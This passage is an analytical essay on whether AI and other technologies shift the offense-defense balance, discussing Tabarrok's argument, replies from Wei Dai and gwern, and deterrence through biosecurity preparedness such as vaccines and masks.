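Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, doubts that AI will give attackers or defenders a decisive advantage. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s without giving hackers such an advantage. Sequencing a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without any noticeable rise in biological attacks. War deaths per person show almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013. He suggests this is because attackers usually have to defend themselves too. Hackers need secure computers, and an invading army has to hold the land it takes.

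Wei Dai noted in a reply that this explanation does not cover someone who wants to destroy the world with a biological weapon, because that person has nothing to defend. The writer gwern, also replying, compared the record with nuclear weapons. Physicists have proposed bombs far more destructive than any that exist. Governments could probably have built them, but few were ever in a position to try, and those few had no practical use for such bombs. A graph of past deaths cannot show the danger from weapons that were possible but never built.

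The evidence in Tabarrok is therefore more reassuring about wars between states than about small groups. The fall in sequencing costs is weak evidence even for biology, since reading a genome is only a small part of what an attacker would have to do. Still, given the record, the burden of proof is on anyone who predicts a sudden change, and beginners' poor results in the laboratory suggest that this is fair.

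*A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* compares defenders with oil buyers. If oil ran out, its users would switch to the next-best fuel, so the price of that fuel limits how much they could lose. Defenders can likewise switch methods when one stops working. For a new disease with no vaccine, however, the next-best method may be keeping people apart, which COVID-19 showed to be very expensive. Filters and good masks could be a cheaper alternative if people had them before the outbreak.

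### More than one balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe define an offense-defense balance only for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of opponents, so there may be no single balance for a government to improve. A program can therefore make a country safer from one enemy while making conflict with another more likely.

A government has good reason not to use a contagious weapon, for example, because the disease could come back and kill its own people. A secret stockpile of vaccine against that disease would weaken this restraint. Rival governments would know this, which makes them even more suspicious of projects like Project Jefferson. Better vaccines cannot solve this problem, though alliances, inspections and treaties might.

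The objection is weaker when applied to lone attackers and small groups. The public is always the defender against them, so it makes sense to ask which side a new tool helps more. They also gain the most from openly available tools, since a state can pay for its own. A government could reduce suspicion among other states by sharing vaccines abroad and buying defenses that protect people in every country.

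Strong defenses might also discourage attacks. RAND's plan for preventing AI-enabled attacks treats public health preparedness as a form of deterrence, according to Axios, and the Belfer Center calls its own strategy "deterrence by resilience". The reasoning is that an attacker gains little by releasing a disease that the target can quickly control. This could deter a state with political aims, but a group that wants to kill as many people as possible might look for another weapon or a country with weaker defenses.
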